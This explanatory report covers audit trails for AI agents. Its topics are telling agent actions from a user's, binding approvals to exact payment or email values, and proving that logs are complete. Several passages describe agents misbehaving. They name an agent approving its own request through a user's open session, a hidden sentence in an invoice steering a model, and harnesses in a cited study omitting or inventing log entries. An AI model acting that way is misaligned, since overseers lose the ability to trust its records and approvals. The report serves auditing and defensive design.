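An agent's request to a service is "often logged indistinguishably from an action taken directly by the user", South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The paper does not measure how often. South recommends delegation as the solution, but notes that it does not cover agents that click and type in a browser in the user's own logged-in session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell these agents' actions from the user's. For such agents, and for any system without a second identity field, the investigator has to rely on indirect clues.

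The most direct sign that software started an action is a program's identifier elsewhere in the log entry. *Audit log events for your enterprise*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, lists several fields that can hold one in ordinary entries, including the OAuth application, the type of automated access, the token and the "user agent", a line of text that a program sends to describe itself. An unfamiliar application should be investigated. But people use applications too, and Okafor might release payments by hand from a phone app that has its own identifier. An agent that controls her browser will usually send the browser's user agent. South also warns that some services let programs register themselves without any link to a real developer, so it may be impossible to trace an identifier to a person.

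A network address can make a person's request look like software's, or software's look like a person's. If Okafor works in an office in Leeds, a request from a data centre suggests a hosted agent, but a remote desktop or a company's private network can also route her own clicks through a data centre. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes coding assistants that run on a developer's own machine, so their requests may come from the same address as the developer's.

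The start of the session shows when someone last proved who they were. In the delegation token above, "auth_time" is 08:55, more than five and a half hours before the payment. Bertocci specifies that this optional value stays fixed when a program renews its token, whereas the issue time changes at each renewal. Jones and colleagues also allow renewal when the user is not present. If the gap is long, software may therefore have acted alone, though many people also work for hours after logging in. AWS's log has similar fields. *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines "creationDate" as the time when the service issued temporary credentials. A second field records whether the user authenticated with a separate device. If it is "true", a person probably handled the device at login, but this is weak evidence that a person started a request made hours later.

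Speed can be strong evidence that software started an action, since, according to AWS, an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. No one reads and releases 140 invoices one at a time in two seconds, but a person who approves them as a batch can also create 140 log entries within the same second. If payments always leave at exactly 02:00:00, a scheduler is almost certainly sending them, but Okafor may have approved them by hand at 16:45 the day before. Slow or irregular timing doesn't prove that a person acted, because an agent may pause for varying times while its model works out the next step.

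The requests that came before the action may also help. Someone who uses the payment screen normally leaves a trail of page requests before pressing the button, while an agent connected directly to the finance system can send only the release request. But a browser agent leaves the same trail as a person.

Investigators should be careful with activity logged during an absence, because it may not settle whether a person or software started the action. If Okafor was on a flight without internet access at 14:32, she did not press the button then, but a colleague with her password might have, or she might have scheduled the payment before boarding. If she was on leave, she might have used her phone. Investigators can also misread the time zone. In London, 14:32 UTC is 14:32 in November but 15:32 in July, which could move an action from a lunch break to a meeting.

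Several clues can have the same cause, so an investigator should not count each as independent support. A data-centre address, a 2 a.m. time stamp and perfectly regular intervals may all come from the same scheduler. Comparing test payments is often more useful. Okafor releases a small payment by hand, the agent releases another, and the investigator compares both records with the disputed entry. If the two test records are identical, the investigator cannot tell from the log whether Okafor or the agent started the disputed payment, and should report that.

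### What AWS and GitHub record

AWS and GitHub both now mark some agents' actions in their logs. How far the marks help depends on how the agent connected.

AWS runs servers that let agents reach its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent reads a file through one of these servers, the log entry records the developer's role and, in a field called "invokedBy", the name of the MCP server. AWS fills in this field itself, so the agent cannot forge or omit it. But the role listed in AWS's sample entry is "DeveloperRole", which several people may share. To find the person, an investigator may need the "sourceIdentity" field, which is available only if an administrator has set it up.

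The log entry has no "invokedBy" mark if the same agent bypasses the MCP server. Coding assistants can usually run commands on the developer's computer, and a command to delete a file goes straight from there to AWS with the developer's credentials. An investigator who searches the log for marked entries would find the files the agent read through the MCP server but miss the one it deleted directly.

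| How the agent connects to AWS | What the log records | What the investigator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Through an MCP server that AWS runs | The developer's identity and the MCP server's name | Whether the customer had switched on logging of "data events", without which these entries are missing |
| Through an MCP server that the customer runs | The identity used, with a tag such as "AI" if the customer's code adds one | The entry that opened the session, which holds the tag, and whether anyone had altered the code |
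| By running commands with the developer's credentials | The developer's identity only | Indirect clues, and the agent's own records |

According to AWS, if the agent connected to an AWS-run server through OAuth, the log also records when a user allowed a program to connect and when the login service issued or renewed its tokens. These entries include the program's client identifier and a session identifier that also appears on later requests. The investigator can use the session identifier to trace a request back to when the user connected the program, perhaps weeks earlier.

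GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists dedicated fields for Copilot agents. "actor_is_agent" is always true for these events, "user" is "the person who initiated the agentic event", and another field identifies the agent's session. If a developer asks Copilot to fix a fault and it opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the log names the developer and marks the actor as an agent. The entry records delegation, and is much better evidence than the Hartwell entry. But the developer started a session, and the agent may have chosen the steps within it, so the "user" field does not show that the developer knew about this pull request.

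The prompt may show what the developer asked for. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that, from July 2026, large customers could send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own monitoring systems. The customer has to enable this, and the service cuts long records to one megabyte. The standard view of agent activity goes back only 180 days. An investigator should also check which log an extract comes from. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists token and user-agent fields for a change of billing plan, but not the agent flag that the enterprise list includes for the same event.

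### How many organisations can tell

Survey evidence suggests that most organisations cannot reliably tell whether a person or software started an action. In a survey published in February by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions across all their environments. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

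On its website, Strata Identity (2026) describes the figure as the share that can trace agents' actions "back to a human sponsor", but the Alliance, in its own announcement, describes it as the share that can trace them "to a human or system". Under the Alliance's wording, a company that could trace the Hartwell payment only as far as "invoice-agent" would count towards the 28%, so the share that can trace actions to a person may be lower.

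A second survey asked more directly whether organisations could tell agents from people. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% could not clearly do so, and that 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. It had 228 responses in January 2026, and its sponsor, Aembit, also sells identity software. Both surveys record what professionals believe about their employers' systems, and neither tested any logs. The sponsors have an interest in a bleak result, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

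Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) independently reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They similarly conclude that few documented deployments reliably ensure that every consequential action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

### Trades that require an answer

Since January 2018, securities firms in the EU have had to state whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for a trade. A firm that executes a transaction in a reportable financial instrument must report it to its national regulator. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 sets out what the report must contain, and it treats the decision to trade separately from the decision about how to carry out the trade.

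Article 8 covers the investment decision. If the firm was trading for itself or managing a client's money at its own discretion, it must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Article 9 covers execution, and requires the firm to identify the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue, the firm that would receive the order, or other conditions of the order. For example, a fund manager might decide to buy 50,000 shares and leave an algorithm to split the order across several exchanges. The report would then give the manager's personal identifier in the investment decision field and the algorithm's code in the execution field. If a program chose the shares and a trader placed the order by hand, the report would give the program's code for the investment decision and the trader's identifier for execution.

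The firm has to give each algorithm a code that is unique to its set of instructions or trading strategy, use the code consistently, and never reassign it. A regulator can therefore find every trade that a given algorithm was responsible for. A name such as "invoice-agent" is less informative if the company replaces the underlying model and keeps the name. South proposes adding the agent's model, provider and version to its identity, which would help distinguish the old model from the new one.

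Mixed decisions are harder to report. If several people make an investment decision, or people and algorithms both contribute to execution, the firm names whichever had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. If a program recommends a trade and a manager accepts it within three seconds, the firm could report the manager as the decision-maker, and the report would not show how little the manager contributed. The fields contain the firm's own judgement about responsibility, so a regulator who doubts it has to ask for the underlying records. Even so, the regime requires firms to take a position before anyone disputes the trade, and reporting a false one is a breach.

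The reporting rules have been under review since 2024, when an amendment to the underlying law required the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to revise them. ESMA consulted on changes in October 2024 and began a wider review in June 2025 to simplify transaction reporting. Anyone reading a report should use the version of the rules in force on the date of the trade.

### Started by software, authorised by a person

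Suppose the investigator obtains the token for the Hartwell payment and finds "invoice-agent" in the "act" field. Software, not Okafor, released the payment at 14:32, but she may still have authorised it. Her standing authorisation from March covered the payment if invoice 20417 matched a purchase order. She might also have confirmed this payment on her phone a minute earlier and left the agent to send it.

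The same is true of a trade with an algorithm's code in both fields, since someone at the firm may have approved the strategy and its limits before the market opened. Once the investigator knows that software started the action, they can no longer infer from the name in the entry that the person decided to take it. If Okafor authorised the payment, the evidence will be in a separate record of what she approved, such as a grant or a confirmation.

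## Matching the action to an approval

Suppose the investigator finds such a record. At 14:31:20 on 12 November, 47 seconds before the payment, Okafor tapped "Approve" on her phone. The tap is evidence that she authorised the Hartwell payment only if she was approving that payment, and not something else the agent asked her about that afternoon. The investigator can compare the two records on four points:

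1. The approval came before the action.
2. It came from an identified person, through a step that the agent could not have completed for her.
3. It covers the values that determine the action's effect. For a payment these include the payee's account and the amount, for an email the recipient and any attached file, and for a software change the exact version of the code.
4. Something other than the software that asked for the approval recorded it.

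Time stamps can be weak evidence of order because they may come from different clocks. If the phone service's clock and the finance system's clock differ by a minute, a gap of 47 seconds doesn't show which event came first. An identifier is more reliable. If the authorization server gives each approval a random identifier, and the finance system copied that identifier into its own entry when it released the payment, the approval must already have existed.

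To identify who approved a request, an investigator needs to know what the agent had access to. An agent that controls Okafor's browser while she is logged in to the authorization server may be able to approve its own request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a phishing-resistant login method such as a passkey, which is a secret key that the user typically unlocks on her own device with a fingerprint or PIN. If the server requires the passkey at each approval, an agent that has only Okafor's open session cannot approve the request.

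The values are where many approvals turn out to be too vague. The delegation token in the previous section named both Okafor and the agent, but its scope was only "payments.release". It would fit a payment of £24,000 to a stranger as well as it fits £18,400 to Hartwell. An extension to OAuth published in 2023, called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for approval of a particular payee and amount. The result is a more specific grant, meaning a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records, with what was approved, by whom and for how long. Simplified, the server's record might read:

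```
{
  "grant": "g-8842",
  "approved_by": "m.okafor",
  "approved_at": "2026-11-12T14:31:20Z",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "payee": "Hartwell Packaging",
  "payee_account": "ending 6819",
  "amount": "18400.00 GBP",
  "invoice": "20417",
  "expires": "2026-11-12T14:41:20Z"
}
```

The software can choose any value that the grant leaves out. If the grant had left out "payee_account", for example, Okafor would have approved a payment to Hartwell, but the agent could have taken the bank details from a forged invoice.

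A standing authorisation contains limits instead of exact values, so the investigator has to check whether the action fell within them. For Okafor's March instruction, this requires the wording in force in November, the invoice, and the purchase order as it stood when the software matched it to the invoice. If someone edited the purchase order afterwards, the current copy may match the invoice even though the version at 14:32 did not, or the reverse.

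The fourth point requires a second writer, which is a party or system that keeps its own record of the same actions and is outside the control of whoever or whatever is being audited. An authorization server run by a different team can fill this role, but the agent's own log can't, even if it is accurate.

### A click in the agent's own window

Many agents ask the user for approval before they act. For example, a box appears in the chat that reads "Release £18,400 to Hartwell Packaging?", and the user clicks "Yes". The agent's software displays the box, receives the click and records it, so a bug in that software, or an attacker who controls it, could produce the same record without a click.

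Section 10.7 of the internet draft by Kasselman and colleagues deals with these boxes. Confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must bind them to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The draft describes how an agent can get one:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for access.
2. The server decides that the request needs the user's explicit confirmation.
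3. It contacts her through a separate channel, for instance with a notification to an app on her phone.
4. She approves or refuses there, so the agent never handles her credentials.
5. If she approves, the server issues the grant, and the agent can go ahead.

The draft uses "authorization" in the engineers' sense. If Okafor clicked "Yes" knowing the payee and the amount, she decided that the payment should happen, which is authorisation as defined earlier. However, the only evidence that she clicked comes from the agent.

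A grant does not always involve a person either. The draft also covers agents that obtain access on their own behalf by presenting their own credentials to the server. The server still records a valid grant, although nobody approved it. An investigator who finds a grant identifier in a log should therefore look up how the agent obtained the grant.

The draft sets out seven things that every audit record must contain at a minimum:

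- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

"Release payment, allowed" would satisfy the fourth item without mentioning £18,400 or Hartwell, so a company could record every required field and still be unable to match the payment to an approval. For privacy, the draft also advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token, so an investigator has to get the details from the authorization server while that server still has them.

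Kasselman and colleagues published the last version under the original title in July 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with *AI Identity Management System*. Zhao examined the first version under that title, from September, which keeps the rule on confirmations and still omits the action's values from its minimum fields. Zhao proposes adding them to those fields and tying each approval to the exact values it covers.

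By autumn 2026, engineers had not settled how to match an action to its approval. In early September, participants on an IETF mailing list discussed at length how to bind OAuth-authorised calls to the specific arguments of an agent's tool call (IETF, 2026). Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that confirmations in the middle of a task may need further design work, because the existing protocol for reaching the user's phone was not made for them.

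Two related mechanisms do capture the values, but neither records a person's approval. In a draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026), the component that decides whether to allow a tool call receives the call's arguments. That component could refuse a payment above £20,000, but it would only be applying an access permission. The other mechanism is the transaction token, which a service can get in exchange for an access token. It is tied to details such as the amount, so an attacker who steals one cannot use it for a larger payment. But the amount comes from the agent's request, and Okafor may never have seen that amount.

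### One claim about email, five sets of records

In Zhao's email example, an auditor tries to match actions to approvals using incomplete records. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example illustrates a method but does not measure how often real logs fail.

A firm's agent reads, summarises and emails documents in one client matter. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. In the narrower form given earlier, this claim covers only the agent's external emails from March 2026 that had attachments. Under version 3 of policy P-7, each of these emails must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the hash of its attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. Grants that the agent obtained for itself do not count.

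The auditor can use three records, each written by a different system. The agent logs its own actions, and the authorization server logs the grants. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

Zhao allows three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email it covers broke the policy. Where the breach consists of a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
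- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every email it covers, and each one complied.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

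State B concerns email tx-19, sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists grant g-5531 for this email. In the authorization server's log, a user called Alvarez approved this grant at 10:02:11, and its recipient and attachment hash are the same as the email's. The gateway recorded delivery to that recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed matches. This email met the policy, but the claim as a whole has no support until the auditor has matched every other delivery in March to an approval.

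State C determines the verdict. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it has none that covers this email, so the claim is contradicted. Alvarez may well have clicked "Yes" and meant it, but P-7 requires a grant. A policy that accepted chat confirmations would have led to a different verdict.

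In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 has neither a grant nor an identifier linking it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than another breach, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In State E, all the signatures in the agent log are valid, but the log lists three external emails with attachments and the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it did not log, the log may have lost an entry (valid signatures do not rule this out), or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so the verdict is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

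Under these verdicts, such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One email was enough to contradict the firm, but support would require a matching grant for every delivery and a reason to believe that they all passed through the gateway. Zhao proves a version of this for approvals. Suppose a person approved an email, and the only record of the approval is the agent's log. In a second history, nobody approved the email but the agent wrote the same log. The auditor would have identical records in both, so any rule that returned "supported" for the first would also return it, wrongly, for the second.

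The proof depends on Zhao's assumption that if an independent server records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. The Hartwell case puts this in doubt, because an agent with access to Okafor's session at the authorization server could give the approval itself and the three records would still agree. The investigator has to check separately how Okafor signed in to approve.

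### Codes tied to an amount and a payee

European banks have had to match approvals to payments since September 2019. PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, with at least two independent factors, as in the DEA's rules on prescriptions. For remote payments, it also requires dynamic linking. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 sets out the details, which the UK kept when it left the EU.

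Under dynamic linking, the bank first tells the payer the amount and the payee. Her authentication then generates a code specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee she agreed to, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the information on her screen from tampering.

If the agent told Okafor that it was paying £1,840 but sent the bank an instruction for £18,400, her banking app would show £18,400, because it gets the figure from the bank, not the agent. If she noticed and refused, the payment would stop. If she approved it, the bank would have good evidence that someone with her phone and fingerprint, most likely Okafor herself, approved £18,400 to that payee. If the agent instead changed the amount after she had approved £1,840, the code from her approval would no longer work.

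The code covers only the amount and the payee, so the bank's record would not show that she was paying invoice 20417. If Hartwell had sent two invoices for £18,400, one genuine and one a duplicate, the same approval would fit either. The company would have to use its own records to connect the payment to the invoice.

The link is weaker still when a payer approves several payments together, because the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees but not to each amount. Software could therefore shift £5,000 from one supplier's payment to another's within Okafor's batch of 140 without changing anything the code has to cover. Many banks bind the code to the whole payment file, which would expose the change, but an investigator should ask the bank what its code covered.

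The bank may also not have had to generate a code. The regulation exempts payments to payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments made through certain dedicated corporate systems that the regulator considers equally secure, among others. A finance system that sends payments straight to the bank may qualify for the last of these exemptions. In that case, any evidence of what Okafor approved will be in the company's records.

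### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Dynamic linking assumes that the payer is present to see the amount. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed for purchases where the payer may be absent. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, will continue standardising the protocol.

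The protocol's basic record is the mandate, a signed digital document. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to sign the contents of the checkout first. Both mandates then include a hash of that signed checkout, so attaching either one to a different basket would create a detectable mismatch. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shopping, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so that, under UCP, the signature from the buyer's side covers the merchant's.

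When the buyer is present, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* resemble dynamic linking with more detail:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that the protocol trusts to obtain the user's informed consent.
3. The trusted surface displays them and authenticates the user, for example by fingerprint.
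4. It signs the mandates with her key and returns them to the agent.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the sale.

When the buyer will be absent, she signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits such as permitted merchants, acceptable items, a maximum price and an expiry time. When the agent later finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive both kinds of mandate and check that the purchase is within the limits.

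In an example from the documentation, the open payment mandate allows up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent then buys a pair of gold trainers for $199. The open mandates are evidence that the buyer agreed to the item, the merchant and the $200 limit. The closed mandates are evidence that the agent chose to buy at $199. Nothing in the mandates suggests that the buyer saw the final price or was present when the agent paid. Her approval gives the same kind of authority as Okafor's instruction to pay matching invoices, but an outsider can check it against each purchase.

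The limits need the same care as those in any standing authorisation. A maximum price applies to each payment separately. If the buyer lets the agent reuse a mandate, she can also set a total budget, which would have caught the ten invoices of £18,400 that each passed under Okafor's limit. The budget works only if whoever checks the mandate keeps a running total. For single purchases, the protocol forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this protection depends partly on the agent following the rule.

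An investigator should also check who signed. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's, and the key in the trainers example is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The signature then proves that the provider vouches for the buyer's consent. The provider's software also chose the trainers, so if the buyer denies having set the limits, the provider has a stake in the dispute. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles, in which case the mandates would still verify but would not come from independent parties.

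| | Dynamic linking | AP2, buyer present | AP2, buyer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | An amount and a payee | A particular basket and its payment | Limits on what the agent may buy |
| What remains open | What the payment is for; individual amounts in some batches | Very little, if the item descriptions are clear | Whatever the limits leave to the agent |
| Who vouches for the approval | The bank | The holder of the user's key, or the agent's provider | The same for the limits; the agent signs the purchase |
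| What the evidence can show | She approved this sum to this payee | She approved this purchase | The purchase was within limits she approved earlier |

### What you see is what you sign

All these designs depend on the screen, because people approve a picture that software makes from the data, while the signature covers the data itself. The cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed this problem in 1998 under the name "what you see is what you sign". A system meets that standard if the signer sees everything she is signing, in a form that means the same to her as to anyone who later relies on it.

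The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 is the most expensive known failure to match an action to its approval. Moving money from one of Bybit's main wallets required signatures from several people, each with a separate hardware device. Attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, altered the web page where the signers checked transactions so that it showed a routine transfer. The devices received a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet, and did not display it in a form the signers could readily understand. The attackers took about $1.5 billion. Every signature was genuine, so a log would have named the signers correctly, even though they had meant to approve the routine transfer.

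A display can mislead even if nobody has tampered with the screen. In 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum described PDF files with both visible and hidden content. The signer signs while the harmless content is showing, and the attacker then switches to the hidden content. Many PDF readers still showed the signature as valid. A payment screen may also be accurate but incomplete. For example, it may show the name "Hartwell Packaging" but leave out an account number that a fraudster has changed.

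Agents add another way for the display to differ from the data, because a language model may write the description that the user reads. Suppose the agent asks Okafor to approve "the usual Hartwell payment" but attaches an instruction to pay £18,400 to a new account. The server would accurately record both the instruction and her approval, but she would have meant to approve a different payment. The model may have summarised the request badly, or a sentence hidden in the invoice may have steered it.

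AP2 addresses this by forbidding the trusted surface to use a language model. Ordinary code with predictable output must display the mandate, so that the price on the screen matches the price in the data. However, the agent still drafts the mandate, and if its item description is vague, the user will see a vague description. AP2's specification states that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but this is true only if the trusted surface worked correctly, which the signatures cannot prove.

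To test an approval, an investigator should find out which software displayed the approval screen, who controlled that software, and whether it used the same data that the server recorded. Ideally the company kept a copy of the screen. Otherwise the investigator can load the recorded data into the version of the software in use that day and check what it displays, including anything visible only after scrolling. If there is no copy and the screen can't be reproduced, the record supports only the finding that Okafor's credential was used to approve an instruction containing these values.

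### Separating the requester from the approver

An approval can match the action on all four points and still break the company's rules if the wrong person gave it. Zhao notes that a common control requires one person to make a payment and another to approve it, with an independent record of the approval. This prevents one dishonest or careless employee from sending money alone.

Agents can defeat this control without anyone intending it. Okafor sets an agent to work on the month's invoices, the agent submits the Hartwell payment, and Okafor approves it. The log lists "invoice-agent" as the requester and "m.okafor" as the approver. A system that checks only whether the two names differ will accept the payment, although Okafor was responsible for both the request and the approval.

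Software teams met the same problem early because coding agents now write much of their code. A colleague usually has to approve a developer's pull request before the change becomes part of the product, and GitHub does not let whoever opened the pull request approve it. But if an agent opens it from its own account, the developer who gave the agent the task looks like an independent reviewer. According to GitHub's documentation, a developer who asks GitHub's own Copilot agent for a pull request cannot supply the required approval. A company that builds its own agent with an ordinary bot account has to set up an equivalent rule itself.

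The following rules prevent the person who set an agent to work from being its only approver:

1. Record who started each agent session, and treat that person as an author of everything the agent produces in it.
2. Require approval from at least one person who is not an author and has not added code to the change.
3. Do not count an approval from software towards that requirement. Otherwise a developer could have one agent write the change and another approve it.
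4. Tie each approval to the exact version of the code, and cancel it if anyone, including the agent, changes the code afterwards.
5. Require someone other than the person or agent who made the last change to approve the final version.
6. Apply the rules to administrators as well, or record every occasion on which one of them overrides the rules.

GitHub has settings for cancelling outdated approvals and for requiring a fresh approval of the latest change. The second setting matters when an agent works under a developer's own credential. If a colleague opened a pull request and the agent then added code to it as the developer, the developer could approve her own agent's work without this setting, because she did not open the pull request.

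Small teams will find the rules hard to follow, because a company with one developer has nobody else to approve her agent's changes. It can have an outside reviewer examine them, or accept the risk and say so in its policy. If the developer approves the changes herself from a second account, the log is worse than one with no approval, because it makes it look as if another person checked them.

To check a past change, the investigator lists everyone who started an agent session, wrote code or added to the pull request, and removes those names from the list of approvers. If nobody is left, the change had no independent approval. If someone is left, the investigator compares the version that person approved with the code that went into the product. Some teams combine a pull request's changes into a single new version when they accept it. This gives the code a new identifier even if nobody altered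 anything after the approval, so the investigator has to compare the code itself.

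## Checking that the log is accurate and complete

Matching an action to an approval works only if the records are accurate and complete. An investigator who finds an approval for every payment in the agent's log still can't tell whether a payment missing from the log was approved. The log may also include a payment that never happened.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if every action of the relevant kind has an entry. A signed, tamper-evident log can have integrity and still be incomplete or false, although companies often offer one as a full audit trail.

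### Hash chains and signatures

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain, a design that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in the late 1990s. The chain uses hashes, the fingerprints from the email example, to tie each entry to the one before it:

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It continues in the same way. The hash for entry number n is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where H is the hash function, eₙ is the entry and ‖ means "joined to".
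4. It sends the latest hash, called the head, to someone outside the company.
5. A checker later recomputes every hash from the entries and compares the last one with the head.

If someone changes the Hartwell payment from £18,400 to £1,840, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The recomputed value no longer matches the head.

The protection depends heavily on step 4. The chain contains no secret, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every link and produce a log that passes the check. The chain is therefore only as reliable as the best outside evidence of what the head was. A value on the operator's own screen is weak evidence, and a countersignature from a service that the agent cannot reach is much better. If someone deletes the newest entries, the rest still form a valid chain, so only a head or a list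 of expected entries kept elsewhere will reveal the loss.

A digital signature stops an outsider from altering an entry unnoticed, but a company that signs its own log has the private key and can sign an altered version. An investigator should therefore ask who holds the key, who has copies of earlier heads, and how often the software sends out new ones. If it sends one a day, someone with enough access can rewrite that day's entries before the next head is sent.

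### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects an entry only once the software has written it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that if an agent makes a payment and writes no entry, no link breaks and a checker has nothing to examine. Sequence numbers don't solve this, because the software numbers its entries, not the agent's actions. The chain also doesn't test whether an entry is true, because the software would hash "Approved by Maria Okafor" the same way whether or not she had approved anything.

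The previous section described Zhao's proof that an agent's own log cannot establish an approval. A similar proof applies to missing actions. Suppose the company claims that every payment its agent made on 12 November had an approval, and consider two possible histories of that day:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent made | Hartwell, Dunmore | Hartwell, Dunmore, Vale |
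| Payments with an approval | Hartwell, Dunmore | Hartwell, Dunmore |
| Payments in the agent's log | Hartwell, Dunmore | Hartwell, Dunmore |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signatures and hashes do not help, because they are also identical. An outside party who holds the heads cannot tell the histories apart either, because it receives only what the agent submits.

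This standard is strict because it requires a rule that never gives a wrong answer. Auditors usually accept less than certainty, and a company may have good reason to believe that its agent logs everything. But that reason has to come from outside the log, such as from tests of the software or a design that makes omissions difficult. *No Decision Without a Record* measures one such design, in which the component that decides whether an agent may act permits an action only after it has safely stored a record. Every action that goes through this component has an entry, but an agent with another route to the bank could still pay without an entry.

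### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

The program that runs an agent, called a harness, carries out the language model's requests, such as editing a file, and usually also logs what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone who was not present can check that log.

A study of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three kept a log that software could only add to, but the harness wrote it. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company also found no such record, and agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Human annotators checked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not these.

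The researchers then added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as expected from how hash chains work. The test also shows how easily a company could present a false record with a valid hash chain.

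Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, this happened in 19. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record. Across the whole study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

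To test readers, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged copies without knowing which were altered.

| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Clean copies judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
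| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, detected about half of the changes. Gemini detected more, but also wrongly flagged two in five of the clean records. The researchers had checked beforehand that a strong model comparing both copies side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The models would probably detect more changes if the forgeries were clumsier, and a stronger model might detect more of any kind. But no model can detect an omission that leaves the record looking exactly like a genuine one.

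The same models could name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. A record may therefore be very useful for finding out what went wrong, even though its reader cannot tell whether it is true. The models were also too confident in their evidence, overestimating by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

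### Comparing two records in both directions

To find omissions and false entries, an investigator needs a second writer, such as the company's bank. The comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, has to go both ways:

1. Choose the account, the period and the type of action, and check that both records cover all of it. Convert the times to one time zone.
2. Find out who writes the second record and whether every action of this type has to pass through that system. A bank statement lists all payments from one account, but not those from an account at another bank.
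3. Choose an identifier that appears in both records, such as a payment reference.
4. Take each item in the second record and look for it in the log. An item without a match may be an action that the log omits.
5. Take each entry in the log and look for it in the second record. An entry without a match may be false, or the action may have failed or still be pending.
6. For each matched pair, compare the values that matter, such as the amount and the payee's account.
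7. Investigate whatever remains, and report any item that nobody can explain.

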